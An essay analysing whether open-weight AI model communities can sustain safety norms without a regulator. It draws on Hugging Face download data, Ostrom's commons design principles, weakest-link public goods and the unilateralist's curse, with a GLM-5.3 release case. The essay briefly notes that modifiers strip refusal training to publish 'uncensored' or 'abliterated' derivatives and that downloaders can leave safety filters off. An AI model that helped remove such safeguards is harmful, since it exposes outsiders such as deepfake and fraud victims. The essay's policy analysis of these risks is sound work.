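# Can open-weight AI communities sustain safety norms without a regulator?

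## Open-weight models, their hosts and the norms at issue

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, change and pass on. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts so that the model can do a task, such as continuing a text or drawing a picture from a caption. A small language model has a few hundred million weights, and the largest open ones have more than a trillion. Anyone who has the file and a computer with enough memory can run the model without its developer's permission or knowledge.

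Companies that keep their weights private run the model on their own servers and sell access to it. They can log users' requests, close accounts and quickly replace a flawed model. A developer that publishes weights gives up these controls on the day of release. From then on, safety depends on the people who host, modify and use the weights. Whether they can maintain safety norms without a regulator depends a good deal on what each of them can see and refuse.

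"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, says that open-source AI must come with its weights and detailed information about its training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% up to 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the training-data information that the definition requires. Outsiders who want to know whether a developer filtered dangerous material out of the training set mostly have to rely on the developer's own account.

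### From a base model to its derivatives

A derivative is a model made from another model, commonly by fine-tuning, merging or compression. Fine-tuning continues training on new examples, which changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ, where θ is the full list of weights and Δ is the change produced by the new examples. A merge combines two or more models that share a structure and needs no training data. The simplest merge is a weighted average, αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂. Compression, which developers usually call quantization, rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop.

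An adapter leaves a model's original weights unchanged. In the most common design, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), whoever modifies the model picks large weight matrices and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each. The software computes with W + BA in place of the original matrix W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold 131,072, less than one percent as many. The resulting file is easy to share but does nothing by itself. To find out what an adapter does, a host has to load it with the larger model and try it, or rely on the uploader's description.

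In safety training, a developer adjusts a model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests. A modifier can undo this by adjusting the weights again. Modifiers openly publish the resulting safeguard-removed models, which they often call "uncensored" or "abliterated". Some developers also supply a separate filter that screens requests or answers, but a downloader can leave it switched off.

### One model from release to reuse

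Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the links between parents and derivatives among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. When they took their snapshot, its family consisted of IBM's base model and 146 derivatives, spread over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies came directly from the base model. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own.

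Only IBM, as the developer, could leave something out of the original training data. It could also test the model, write up the results, and delay or cancel the model's release. It could attach a licence with conditions, or put the files behind a gate, a page where downloaders must first accept terms or identify themselves. After release, IBM could withdraw its own copy or publish a better version, but it could not control the copies other people had made.

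The host in this case is Hugging Face, a US company that Nvidia has agreed to buy. Civitai hosts image-generation models and adapters. A host can scan uploads for malicious code, read the model card (a model's documentation page), act on complaints, take files down and ban accounts. It can also run a model to see what it does, but it could hardly do so for every model. According to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, users added about 2 million repositories of all kinds to Hugging Face in the first ten months of 2026, which works out to more than 6,500 a day.

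The modifier, who fine-tunes Granite, knows what went into the new training data and is usually the first to see how the altered model behaves. The modifier could rerun the developer's safety tests and decline to publish if the results got worse, but nobody else is in a position to insist on this beforehand.

Redistributors convert models into formats that run well on particular hardware or software, then upload them again. They could decline to convert a model whose card advertises that its refusals have been removed, and they could include the original model's warnings and licence with the weights. Their choices reach many people. In Longpre and colleagues' data on models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the redistributor lmstudio-community had the most downloads of any account, with 16.4%. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model made headlines in January 2025, had 9.6%.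 Together, lmstudio-community and two similar accounts, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of the year's downloads.

Users can read a model's card and choose a different model. If they run the model on their own machines, the prompts and answers stay there, so its developers and hosts can't check what it is used for.

Information gets lost along this route. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". The licence changed in roughly 15% of the 320,065 parent–child pairs they examined, mostly from restrictive terms to permissive ones, and sometimes against the parent's terms. They suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. That is plausible, though carelessness would produce some of the same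 pattern. A derivative appears in the family trees only if its uploader names the parent, so the figure of 146 is a minimum.

If IBM discovered a serious fault in Granite a year after release, it could delete its own files, and Hugging Face could delete the derivatives it knows of. Copies on private disks, company servers and other hosts, such as ModelScope, would still work. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that even a large deployment may register as a single download, because a firm can copy the model once and then serve it from its own infrastructure. Neither the developer nor the host has a list of where the copies are, so they could only ask people to delete them, which is why the decisions people make before uploading a model matter most.

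### Scale and concentration

Hugging Face (2026) reported that it had grown to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. 凤凰网 reported that the number of models had passed 3 million by the end of November 2026. According to a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*), 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

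Hugging Face also reports that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of downloads. This is probably a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues give the same 49.6% for a sample of 2,875 models, which they assembled by taking the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Usage is extremely concentrated either way.

Downloads are a weak guide to danger. Among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters accounted for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻. Many small models do routine tasks. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was an explicit-image detector, which websites may well use for moderation. The largest open models are rarely downloaded by comparison, but they tend to be the most capable, and Mozilla puts open models only about four months behind the best closed ones.

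About 44,000 repositories account for nearly all downloads, and a host could conceivably review that many. If the main developers and repackagers agreed on safety norms, those norms would cover a large part of ordinary use. But a harmful derivative needs only one interested downloader to matter, and it can go unnoticed among the millions of files that almost nobody opens.

The makers of open models have also become harder to coordinate. Longpre and colleagues report that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022. Then Stable Diffusion, an open image-generation model, was released, and thousands of people began making adapters for artistic styles. Companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%. A norm that only companies agree on now fails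 to cover a large part of what people download.

The other big change is the rise of Chinese developers. Three published counts of downloads all put China ahead, but they differ widely on its share. Longpre and colleagues give China 17.1% and the United States 15.8% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a table for 2025, apparently from the same project, with 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States. Hugging Face puts China at 41% over the year before March 2026. Much of the gap must come from the method of counting. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day and arrive at 2.2 billion over five years, whereas the table in The Decoder has 2.7 billion for China in a single year. The shares also depend on whether a repackaged copy of a Chinese model is credited to the repackager or the original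 developer.

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 of the main language models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, alone had 942.1 million. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a feedback loop behind this growth in which low prices and published weights bring adoption, adoption speeds up improvement, and better models bring more adoption.

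Qwen's lead is larger still among derivatives. Lambert and Brand, who exclude repackaged copies and models with five downloads or fewer, find that modifiers based only 1% of their new models on Qwen in January 2024, but 69% by February 2026. The total number of Qwen derivatives depends on the definition. Hugging Face counted over 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, gives 151,448. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) reports that South Korean developers built 49.3% of the 1,845 models they published between January and August 2026 on Chinese bases, up from 1.2% in 2023. Most new language-model derivatives now start from Alibaba's choices about what to filter out of Qwen's training data and what to teach the model to refuse, whichever country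 the modifier lives in.

### Norms, laws, contracts, house rules and conventions

A norm is a rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. For example, a hobbyist follows a norm when they decide not to share a model made to depict real people sexually without their consent because other hobbyists would disapprove. If a parliament makes sharing such models a crime and prosecutors pursue offenders, the rule is a law, and it applies even to people whose friends all approve. If a developer writes the prohibition into a licence, it is a contract term, which binds those who accept the licence and which the developer must enforce at its own expense. If Civitai or Hugging Face bans such uploads, the ban is a house rule, which the site's moderators enforce by removing files or closing accounts.

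Some shared practices are conventions, which last without disapproval because each newcomer gains by following them once others do. For example, a modifier who names the parent model in the metadata gets the new model listed with the rest of the family, where people looking for a derivative will find it. Safety norms mostly lack this property. Testing a model before release takes time, and a modifier who keeps the refusals in will lose the users who want none. Someone who follows a safety norm while others ignore it may end up worse off, so it is an open question whether such norms can last without some form of punishment.

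It can be hard to tell which kind of rule people are following. A site may have no sexual deepfakes because its members are considerate or only because its moderators are strict. The best test is probably how the same people behave on a site that doesn't ban such deepfakes.

Central enforcement means that a public authority has the legal power to compel every developer and host in its territory. A host such as Hugging Face can delete a file and ban the uploader only on its own site, and the uploader can post the same file on another host that afternoon. Governments have a milder version of this problem because their power stops at the border. If a student in Seoul adapts a Chinese company's model and publishes the result on an American site, a strict regulator in any one of the three countries would control only part of the process.

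### The five norms

Five safety norms are at issue. They differ in who has to keep them and in how easily anyone else could notice a breach.

- Assess and document a model's risks before release. This falls to the developer. Anyone can see whether a document exists, but judging the tests behind it takes expertise and often the developer's cooperation.
- Leave dangerous material out of the training data, or filter it out. Instructions for making pathogens are an obvious case. Where the developer does not disclose the data, outsiders can at best probe the finished model for what it knows.
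- Keep safeguards in derivatives. The burden here is on modifiers and, to a lesser degree, on the redistributors who copy their work. Many breaches are easy to find, because people who strip out refusals often advertise the fact in the model's name.
- Do not share models made to depict real people sexually without their consent. This concerns the makers of image models and adapters, and the hosts that store them. The people harmed are often outsiders, with no account on the site and no voice in its rules.
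- Label risky files and put them behind a gate. The uploader writes the label and the host supplies the gate. Gates are still uncommon: gated models made up about 3.6% of downloads in 2025 in the sample of Longpre and colleagues. A single person who passes the gate can also upload the file again somewhere else without one.

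## Ostrom's design principles and how far they fit shared model weights

People who follow a burdensome rule while others break it face a problem that scholars have studied for decades in pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. The best-known account is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, which Hardin scored as nearly +1, but bears only a fraction of −1 because all the herdsmen share the harm from the extra grazing. Every herdsman reasons the same way and keeps adding animals until overgrazing ruins the pasture.

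Suppose an extra animal earns its owner g and does damage D, which n herdsmen share equally. The owner gains by adding it whenever g is larger than D/n, but the group loses whenever D is larger than g. With 100 herdsmen, an owner who earns 1 from an animal will still add it if it does 50 in damage, because the owner's share is only 0.5.

Hardin thought private ownership could save a pasture. Nobody can fence the air or a river, so he wanted pollution controlled by laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. The only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". In a later entry for the economics site Econlib, he limited his prediction of ruin to "unmanaged" commons. Some English villages had protected their pastures by capping the number of animals each herdsman could graze. Among the Hutterites, a North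 American religious community that shares its goods, shame was enough to keep members contributing until a colony grew to about 150 people.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued that Hardin's pasture was a special case. Anyone could use it and no rule limited them (open access), whereas many real pastures belong to a defined group that makes its own rules. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom and colleagues (1999) accepted that tragedies happen but objected to picturing users as trapped in a situation they cannot change. Ostrom (1990) had already examined pastures, forests and canals in *Governing the Commons*, where users had governed these resources for periods ranging from 100 to more than 1,000 years. All were common-pool resources, meaning that it was hard to keep people out and that whatever one person took was unavailable to others. She called the users' institutions successful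 but strongly doubted that they were optimal.

### The irrigators of Valencia

Near Valencia, Spain, the River Turia feeds eight main canals that water about 16,000 hectares. More than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare. Rain is scarce, and stealing water in a dry season might save a farmer's whole crop, so the temptation can be very strong.

The farmers on seven of the canals run their own irrigation communities. When water is low, as it usually is, they take it in a fixed order from the head of the canal to the tail. Each farmer in turn opens the gate and takes as much as the crops need, provided none is wasted. Anyone who isn't ready must wait for the next round.

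This arrangement lets farmers monitor each other with little extra effort. A farmer whose turn is near has to be at the canal anyway and can see what the people ahead are doing. The canals are also patrolled by ditch-riders, who work for the syndic, an official whom the farmers elect every two or three years and who must own and farm land on the same canal. The farmers watch the ditch-riders too, and a syndic who allocates water unfairly can lose the job.

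The syndic can fine people who break the rules. Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics act as judges, except the one whose canal is involved. There are no lawyers, and the court decides immediately while other farmers watch.

The best figures come from Castellón, a nearby district with a similar system, where the books of fines for 1443 and 1486 survive. They list 441 and 499 fines. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers brought the rest, and 42% of the offences were attempts to get water illegally. Ostrom estimated that about 1,000 households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in total. The roughly 200 recorded thefts a year were 0.8% of that total. Guards must have missed some, but even four times as many thefts would be only about 3%. The estimate is rough because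 it assumes a two-week rotation and counts every turn as a temptation to steal. Few farmers would have wanted extra water in a wet month, so the rate during droughts was probably higher.

The fines were too small to explain this on their own. Ostrom argues that watching and complying support each other. Farmers who see others keeping to their turns have less reason to fear being cheated, and those who cheat lose standing among people they will meet at the canal for the rest of their lives.

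Donna and Espín-Sánchez (2019), in *Water Theft As Social Insurance*, offer another explanation, based on trials in the Spanish town of Mula between 1851 and 1948. The judges were farmers, and the average fine was 5 pesetas, about a day's wage. They punished repeat offenders more harshly for the same offence, so a farmer who stole once gave up leniency that he might need far more in a later drought. This doesn't seem to have been true everywhere, because the Castellón books show no large punishments for people who stole repeatedly.

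Ostrom calls something a rule only if most of the people it affects know about it and expect others to watch for breaches and punish them. By that standard, a request on a model card is not yet a rule if nobody checks whether people follow it.

### The eight principles and the evidence for them

The villages and canals in Ostrom's study had very different rules, so she looked for features the rules shared and arrived at eight design principles. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles against later research and split three of them in two. For each principle, they counted the cases that supported it, where a successful community had the feature or a failed one lacked it, and the cases that contradicted it. The last column below gives the number of supporting cases for every contrary one.

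| Principle | What Ostrom found | Translation to model sharing | Supporting cases per contrary case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends. | People know who may upload and download, and which models the rules cover. | 5.3 (users); 2.2 (resource) |
| 2. Rules that fit | Limits suit local conditions, and benefits match what each user puts in. | Rules suit the type of model, and those who profit from models help to test and document them. | 5.0 (conditions); 10.0 (benefits) |
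| 3. Collective choice | Most people under the everyday rules can help change them. | Modifiers, redistributors and users can help change a host's upload rules. | 2.8 |
| 4. Monitoring | Monitors check the resource and its users, and are users or answer to them. | People who share models check the files, or choose those who do. | 3.8 (monitors exist); 11.7 (they answer to users) |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the breach. | A host asks for a missing label, then removes the file, then closes the account. | 2.3 |
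| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally. | An uploader can contest a removal without going to court. | 3.2 |
| 7. Right to organise | Governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. | The law leaves projects and hosts free to set and enforce rules. | 2.2 |
| 8. Nested layers | In larger systems, small groups work within bigger ones. | Projects make rules within a host's rules, and hosts coordinate with each other. | 2.0 |

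Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and drew 77 cases from them. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means much of the criticism was theoretical. The best-supported feature was having monitors who are users or answer to users. Of the cases with enough information to judge, 27 of 29 successful communities had such monitors, compared with one of nine failures. The pattern was weaker for graduated sanctions, which were present in 13 of 17 successes and 7 of 19 failures.

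These are associations, and the condition of a resource can affect which rules people adopt. Cox and colleagues cite a study of 95 village forests in India in which forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was in trouble. Many case reports also did not cover some of the principles. The reviewers worked at Indiana University, where Ostrom's colleagues had built their database of cases, and Ostrom commented on the manuscript. Their precautions against bias included having two people score every study and keeping the lower score when the two disagreed. They conclude that the principles make success more likely but do not guarantee it. Success does not require all eight principles either. Donna and Espín-Sánchez mention work by the historian Samuel Garrido, who found that Spanish irrigation communities do not follow them all.

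A more serious limit for model sharing is that Cox and colleagues did not analyse large systems without a local community. Hugging Face has 13 million users, compared with about 1,000 households in Castellón. Cox and colleagues think some of the principles, such as low-cost ways of resolving conflicts, could plausibly carry over to larger systems, but they can't test this with their data.

These communities also operated within legal systems. Swiss villages, cantons and the federal state accept the authority of grazing associations. Farmers on the irrigation canals of northern New Mexico still rely on water-sharing agreements that territorial courts settled more than a century ago. Ostrom's cases show that users can manage without a regulator who writes and polices their everyday rules, but the cases are weaker evidence about what happens when no court or government supports a community.

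### What sharing a model can use up

Economists classify goods by whether people can practically be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A loaf of bread is a private good, because its owner can withhold it and only one person can eat it. Access to a closed model through a paid account is close to a club good, because the company can shut people out but one customer's use barely affects another's. Canal water is a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep people from taking it and what one person takes is unavailable to others. Published weights are a public good, or close to one, because anyone can get them and a download leaves every other copy intact, so the damage D from one more download in Hardin's sum is zero.

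Charlotte Hess and Ostrom addressed this difficulty in a 2007 book on knowledge as a commons. They argued that copying information does not diminish it, but storing it, curating it and tracking its origin take labour and equipment, which can run short. Garrido-Merchán (2026) builds on this argument in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. In *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common*, Linåker and Runeson (2022) studied three open-data projects, which shared road images, alarm data from a research facility, and job advertisements. They similarly concluded that the scarce resource was the effort needed to keep the data useful.

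For model hosts, moderators' time is the clearest example of a shared resource that can be used up. Hugging Face gains thousands of repositories a day, and every careless upload takes a little of the moderators' time, leaving less for the rest.

Trust in files can also be depleted. Downloaders rely on the uploader's name, the model card and the host's scans. If a few popular files turned out to contain malicious code, people would become warier of even honest uploaders.

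A host also has a reputation with its bank, its payment company and the courts. If a payment company drops the host because of one group's uploads, everyone who buys or sells there loses out. This resembles Hardin's pasture, except that the host can shut people out by closing their accounts. No one controls access to public tolerance of open release in this way. A scandal over one derivative could lead a parliament to restrict all developers, including those who tested their models carefully. Tolerance comes closest to a common-pool resource, but it is the hardest to measure, and it is unclear how much of it a single incident uses up.

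Garrido-Merchán applies commons theory to AI more broadly, using a taxonomy that crosses five layers (data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy) with Ostrom's eight principles. To count as commons-governed, an arrangement must let a defined community decide who gets access, who contributes and who benefits. Most open-weight models fail this test because one company makes the decisions, as Alibaba does for Qwen. BLOOM, a language model built on a public supercomputer by the open scientific collaboration BigScience, comes much closer. Garrido-Merchán rates graduated sanctions as one of the least developed areas, because AI communities have few penalties short of exclusion. The ratings are the author's own judgement, but this one is plausible.

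The argument is weaker for the weights themselves. Garrido-Merchán concedes that use does not deplete them once they are public, but says that their governance is "subtractable" because the developer chooses how to release them. However, other people's use does not reduce the developer's power to make that choice. It is more convincing to treat the weights as a public good and the services around them as the commons.

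Writers on knowledge commons have mostly worried about people contributing too little. Linåker and Runeson conclude that a natural commons has to limit consumption, whereas a digital one has to encourage both use and contributions. Safety norms often require the opposite, because some uploads should not happen at all. Garrido-Merchán lists five ways an AI commons can fail, which are false claims of openness, dependence on scarce computing power, free-riding, the energy cost of scale, and the burden of governance itself, but does not include misuse that harms outsiders. Ruhaak, Bloom and colleagues (2021) address such harm more directly in *A Practical Framework for Applying Ostrom’s Principles to Data Commons Governance*. They say that rules should limit harm from the use of shared data and that people affected by the rules should be able to influence them, which could give people depicted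 in deepfakes a say. Their framework is a planning guide and does not test whether communities that follow it succeed.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

The main objection to applying Ostrom's findings to model sharing concerns who gets hurt:

1. Irrigators who took too much water harmed other irrigators in the same community.
2. That was a main reason why the irrigators watched and punished one another.
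3. People who misuse an open-weight model mostly harm outsiders, who have no part in sharing models or in setting the rules.
4. People who share models have no other reason of similar strength to police one another.
5. They therefore have a weaker motive to police one another than the irrigators had.

If this is right, the problem is worse than Hardin's. His herdsmen would all be better off with a limit that everyone obeyed, so they have a reason to agree on one. Suppose misuse does total harm D, a fraction m of that harm falls on members of the community, and policing costs c. Members who care only about their own losses will pay for policing only if mD is greater than c. In Valencia m was close to 1, but if m is close to 0 for open-weight models, even a perfectly united community gains little from enforcement.

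The irrigators mostly harmed one another, since stolen water usually came out of a neighbour's supply. But some harm spread beyond one canal's community and needed a larger body to deal with it. Farmers downstream fought with those upstream, and the syndics of Valencia's seven canals had to meet as a second tribunal to coordinate when water was low.

It is less obvious that they policed each other because they were the victims. Guards began most of the Castellón cases as part of their job. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who enforced the grazing limit kept half of the fines. In some Japanese villages, detectives patrolled the common land on horseback and could demand cash and sake from trespassers. A guard evidently doesn't need to be a victim, but somebody has to want the guard there and check that the work gets done. In these villages, the people who depended on the land did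 both.

Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal. In one, local users hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were beginning to take too much timber. Two forests are weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the high score for monitors who answer to users. Other researchers in the review found that cooperation weakens when people depend less on the resource. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor went further, arguing that the key feature Ostrom's successful cases shared was "a community of mutually vulnerable actors". On this evidence, premise 2 is broadly right, although exposure to harm works largely through who hires and supervises the guards.

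Outsiders bear most of the harm from the most serious breaches of a community's norms, but not from some routine ones. The targets of sexual deepfakes are often outsiders, as are the victims of fraudsters who use models with their safeguards removed. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, members of the community would suffer along with everyone else, but Hugging Face's 13 million users are less than 0.2% of the world's population. Malicious code in a model file, however, harms the members who download it, and poor documentation wastes the time of those who modify the model next.

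Hardin's passage on pollution fits these serious harms better than his pasture does, because the uploader puts something harmful into the world instead of taking something out. But Hardin's polluters were "fouling our own nest", which gave them a shared interest in stopping. Someone who uploads an adapter for making deepfakes is more like a factory owner whose waste flows to a town downstream. Hardin also wanted a majority of the people affected to agree to the coercion. Here, those people would include the targets of deepfakes, who can vote for a legislature but not on a host's rules. This is one reason a purely internal solution looks doubtful for this norm.

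Premise 4 is the weakest. Misuse can hurt the community by threatening the resources that sharing uses up. An uploader who only mildly dislikes deepfake adapters may still report them if they could lead the host's payment company to drop it. This motive works only if outsiders notice the misuse and hold the whole site responsible. Each member bears a small part of the loss, and one who can move to another host bears even less. The motive also gives people a reason to keep misuse out of the news, which is easier than stopping it. And it depends on a payment company's or government's willingness to act, so a community that behaves well for this reason is not really governing itself.

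Some people will also object to misuse simply because it hurts others. Ostrom assumed that people adopt norms as well as calculating their own losses, and her work doesn't rule out concern for strangers. In one Zimbabwean district that Cox and colleagues discuss, villagers preferred negotiating a consensus about water to imposing penalties. But those villagers already had ties through family, shared work, churches and savings clubs. Someone who uploads models under a pseudonym may have no such ties to other uploaders, let alone to the people a model harms.

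If the objection is right, we would expect people who share models to act readily against malicious code, which harms them, but to do much less about models with their safeguards removed and adapters for making deepfakes until an outsider threatens the host.

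## What a norm achieves when some developers ignore it

Even if the people who share models police one another, a few will ignore a norm that nearly everyone else follows. The damage they can do depends on the kind of harm.

Some harms grow with the number of releases. An adapter for making deepfakes of one actress hurts her, and an adapter for another actress hurts someone else, so halving the number of such adapters roughly halves the number of victims. Other harms become possible with a single release. If one developer publishes a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, anyone who wants that help can get it, so it makes little difference whether other developers publish similar models. Many harms are mixed. One release may be enough to make a new type of fraud possible, but the total damage depends on how many fraudsters use it.

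Suppose 50 developers each have a dangerous model, and each independently withholds it with probability 0.98. The chance that all of them withhold is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one developer releases its model. To bring that chance below 5%, each developer would have to withhold with a probability of about 0.999 (the fiftieth root of 0.95 is 0.99897). But if the harm is proportional to the number of releases, 98% compliance prevents 98% of the harm expected if all 50 released their models.

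| Probability that each developer holds back | Harm avoided if it grows with the number of releases | Chance of at least one release, 50 developers | Chance of at least one release, 5 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 99% | 41% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 64% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 5% | 0.5% |

These figures are for a single decision. If the same 50 developers face ten such decisions, there is a 39% chance of at least one release, even if each developer has a 0.999 probability of withholding each time.

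### Goods that depend on the weakest contributor

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) that the amount of a public good can equal the smallest contribution (a weakest-link good) or the largest (a best-shot good). Economists had assumed it was always the sum of all contributions. A sea wall around a low-lying island is a weakest-link good when each landowner builds the part along their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch is wasted effort.

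Protection from a harm that a single release can cause is a weakest-link good. If 49 of 50 developers hold back and one publishes, nobody is protected. The models themselves are closer to a best-shot good, because the most capable one that anyone publishes determines how capable a model everyone can download.

People have less reason to free-ride on weakest-link goods because they can't rely on others to make up for what they don't contribute. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had subjects contribute one after another and confirmed the theory's prediction that free-riding would be least for weakest-link goods and greatest for best-shot goods.

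However, this depends on each developer trusting the rest. Suppose a developer gives up a benefit worth c by holding back, and gains b if nobody releases. If 49 others each hold back with probability p, holding back is worthwhile only if b × p^49 is greater than c. At p = 0.98, the others all hold back 37% of the time, so c has to be less than 37% of b. At p = 0.9, c has to be less than 1% of b. A fairly small loss of confidence in the others can therefore remove a self-interested developer's reason to comply. Holding back may still make sense for someone who thinks publishing is wrong whatever others do.

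### When developers are connected or unequal

Real developers do not decide independently, because they read the same test results and watch each other's releases. If each of 50 developers complied 98% of the time and they all always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be only 2%. If they instead took turns so that exactly one broke the norm every time, each would still comply 98% of the time, but a release would be certain. The compliance rate alone is therefore very little help in estimating the risk of harms that a single release can cause.

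Developers also differ in reliability. Suppose 49 developers each hold back with probability 0.999 and one with probability 0.5. Average compliance is about 99%, yet the chance that at least one releases is 52%. Making the 49 perfectly reliable would lower it only to 50%, whereas persuading the reluctant developer to hold back with probability 0.9 would lower it to 14%. For this type of harm, effort to persuade the least willing capable developer reduces risk far more than another signature from a developer who already agrees.

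It helps that far fewer than 50 developers can build the most dangerous models at any given time, but others catch up. In April 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, because the model could write sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). On 14 August the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3, which has broadly similar abilities, and it published the weights about two weeks later. Anthropic's restraint therefore gave defenders a head start of less than five months. In that time, trusted defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

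Z.ai's release was also intentional, unlike a lapse that happens 2% of the time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. It warned of the model's hacking ability and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. It then published the weights as planned because it thought publishing was right.

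### The unilateralist's curse

Developers with good motives can still make a dangerous release. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) imagine several people who all care only about the common good and can each take some step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group, because whoever is most optimistic about the step decides whether it happens.

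The chance that at least one developer misjudges a harmful model rises quickly with the number of developers. Suppose publishing a certain model would do net harm, with a true value of −1. Five well-meaning developers each estimate this value, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing would do good, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is 58%. With 50 such developers, that chance is more than 99.9%, even though most of them judge correctly.

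Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. Developers could apply it by pooling their judgements. Averaging the five developers' estimates would cut the chance of a mistaken release to about 1%, and a majority vote would cut it to 3%. If they can't confer, each can demand stronger evidence before publishing. Five developers would be no more likely to release the model by mistake than one deciding alone if each published only when its estimate was above roughly 0.8, rather than above zero. With 50 developers, that threshold rises to about 1.7. Neither approach corrects an error that all the developers share, such as one caused by a common test that misses a dangerous ability.

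Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may well have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bidders who understand this can bid lower. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues similarly that the unilateralist's curse is a problem for people who fail to allow for it, rather than a flaw in collective action that affects every agent. This is right but incomplete, because a developer who wants to allow for the curse needs some idea of how many others face the same choice, and the remedy fails if even one of them doesn't apply it. In the example, a single developer who keeps the bar at zero brings back the full 16% risk, however careful the other 49 are.

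A broader objection is that acting alone has usually been good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support the principle of conformity. This is a serious objection to applying the principle to every open release, since most models are harmless and waiting for general agreement would let the most timid developer hold up useful work. The objection is weaker for a release that could do severe harm and that nobody can take back, because a good average record can include a few disasters.

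GLM-5.3 fits the theory only in part. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to the restricted access of Mythos. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced cyber-defence tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Critics replied that safeguards become harder to enforce once others can download and alter a model. Z.ai and Anthropic may well have disagreed about how much harm publication would do. But averaging their estimates would not settle the dispute, because they also disagreed about who should have such tools, and each had a commercial interest in its own answer.

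### Marginal risk and GLM-5.3

The harm from a release also depends on what people could already do with existing software, web searches and other models. The danger a release adds beyond that is its marginal risk. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk the central test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found that research at the time was insufficient to measure it for most kinds of misuse of open models. In their worked examples, they judged it low for the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable for sexual images made without consent.

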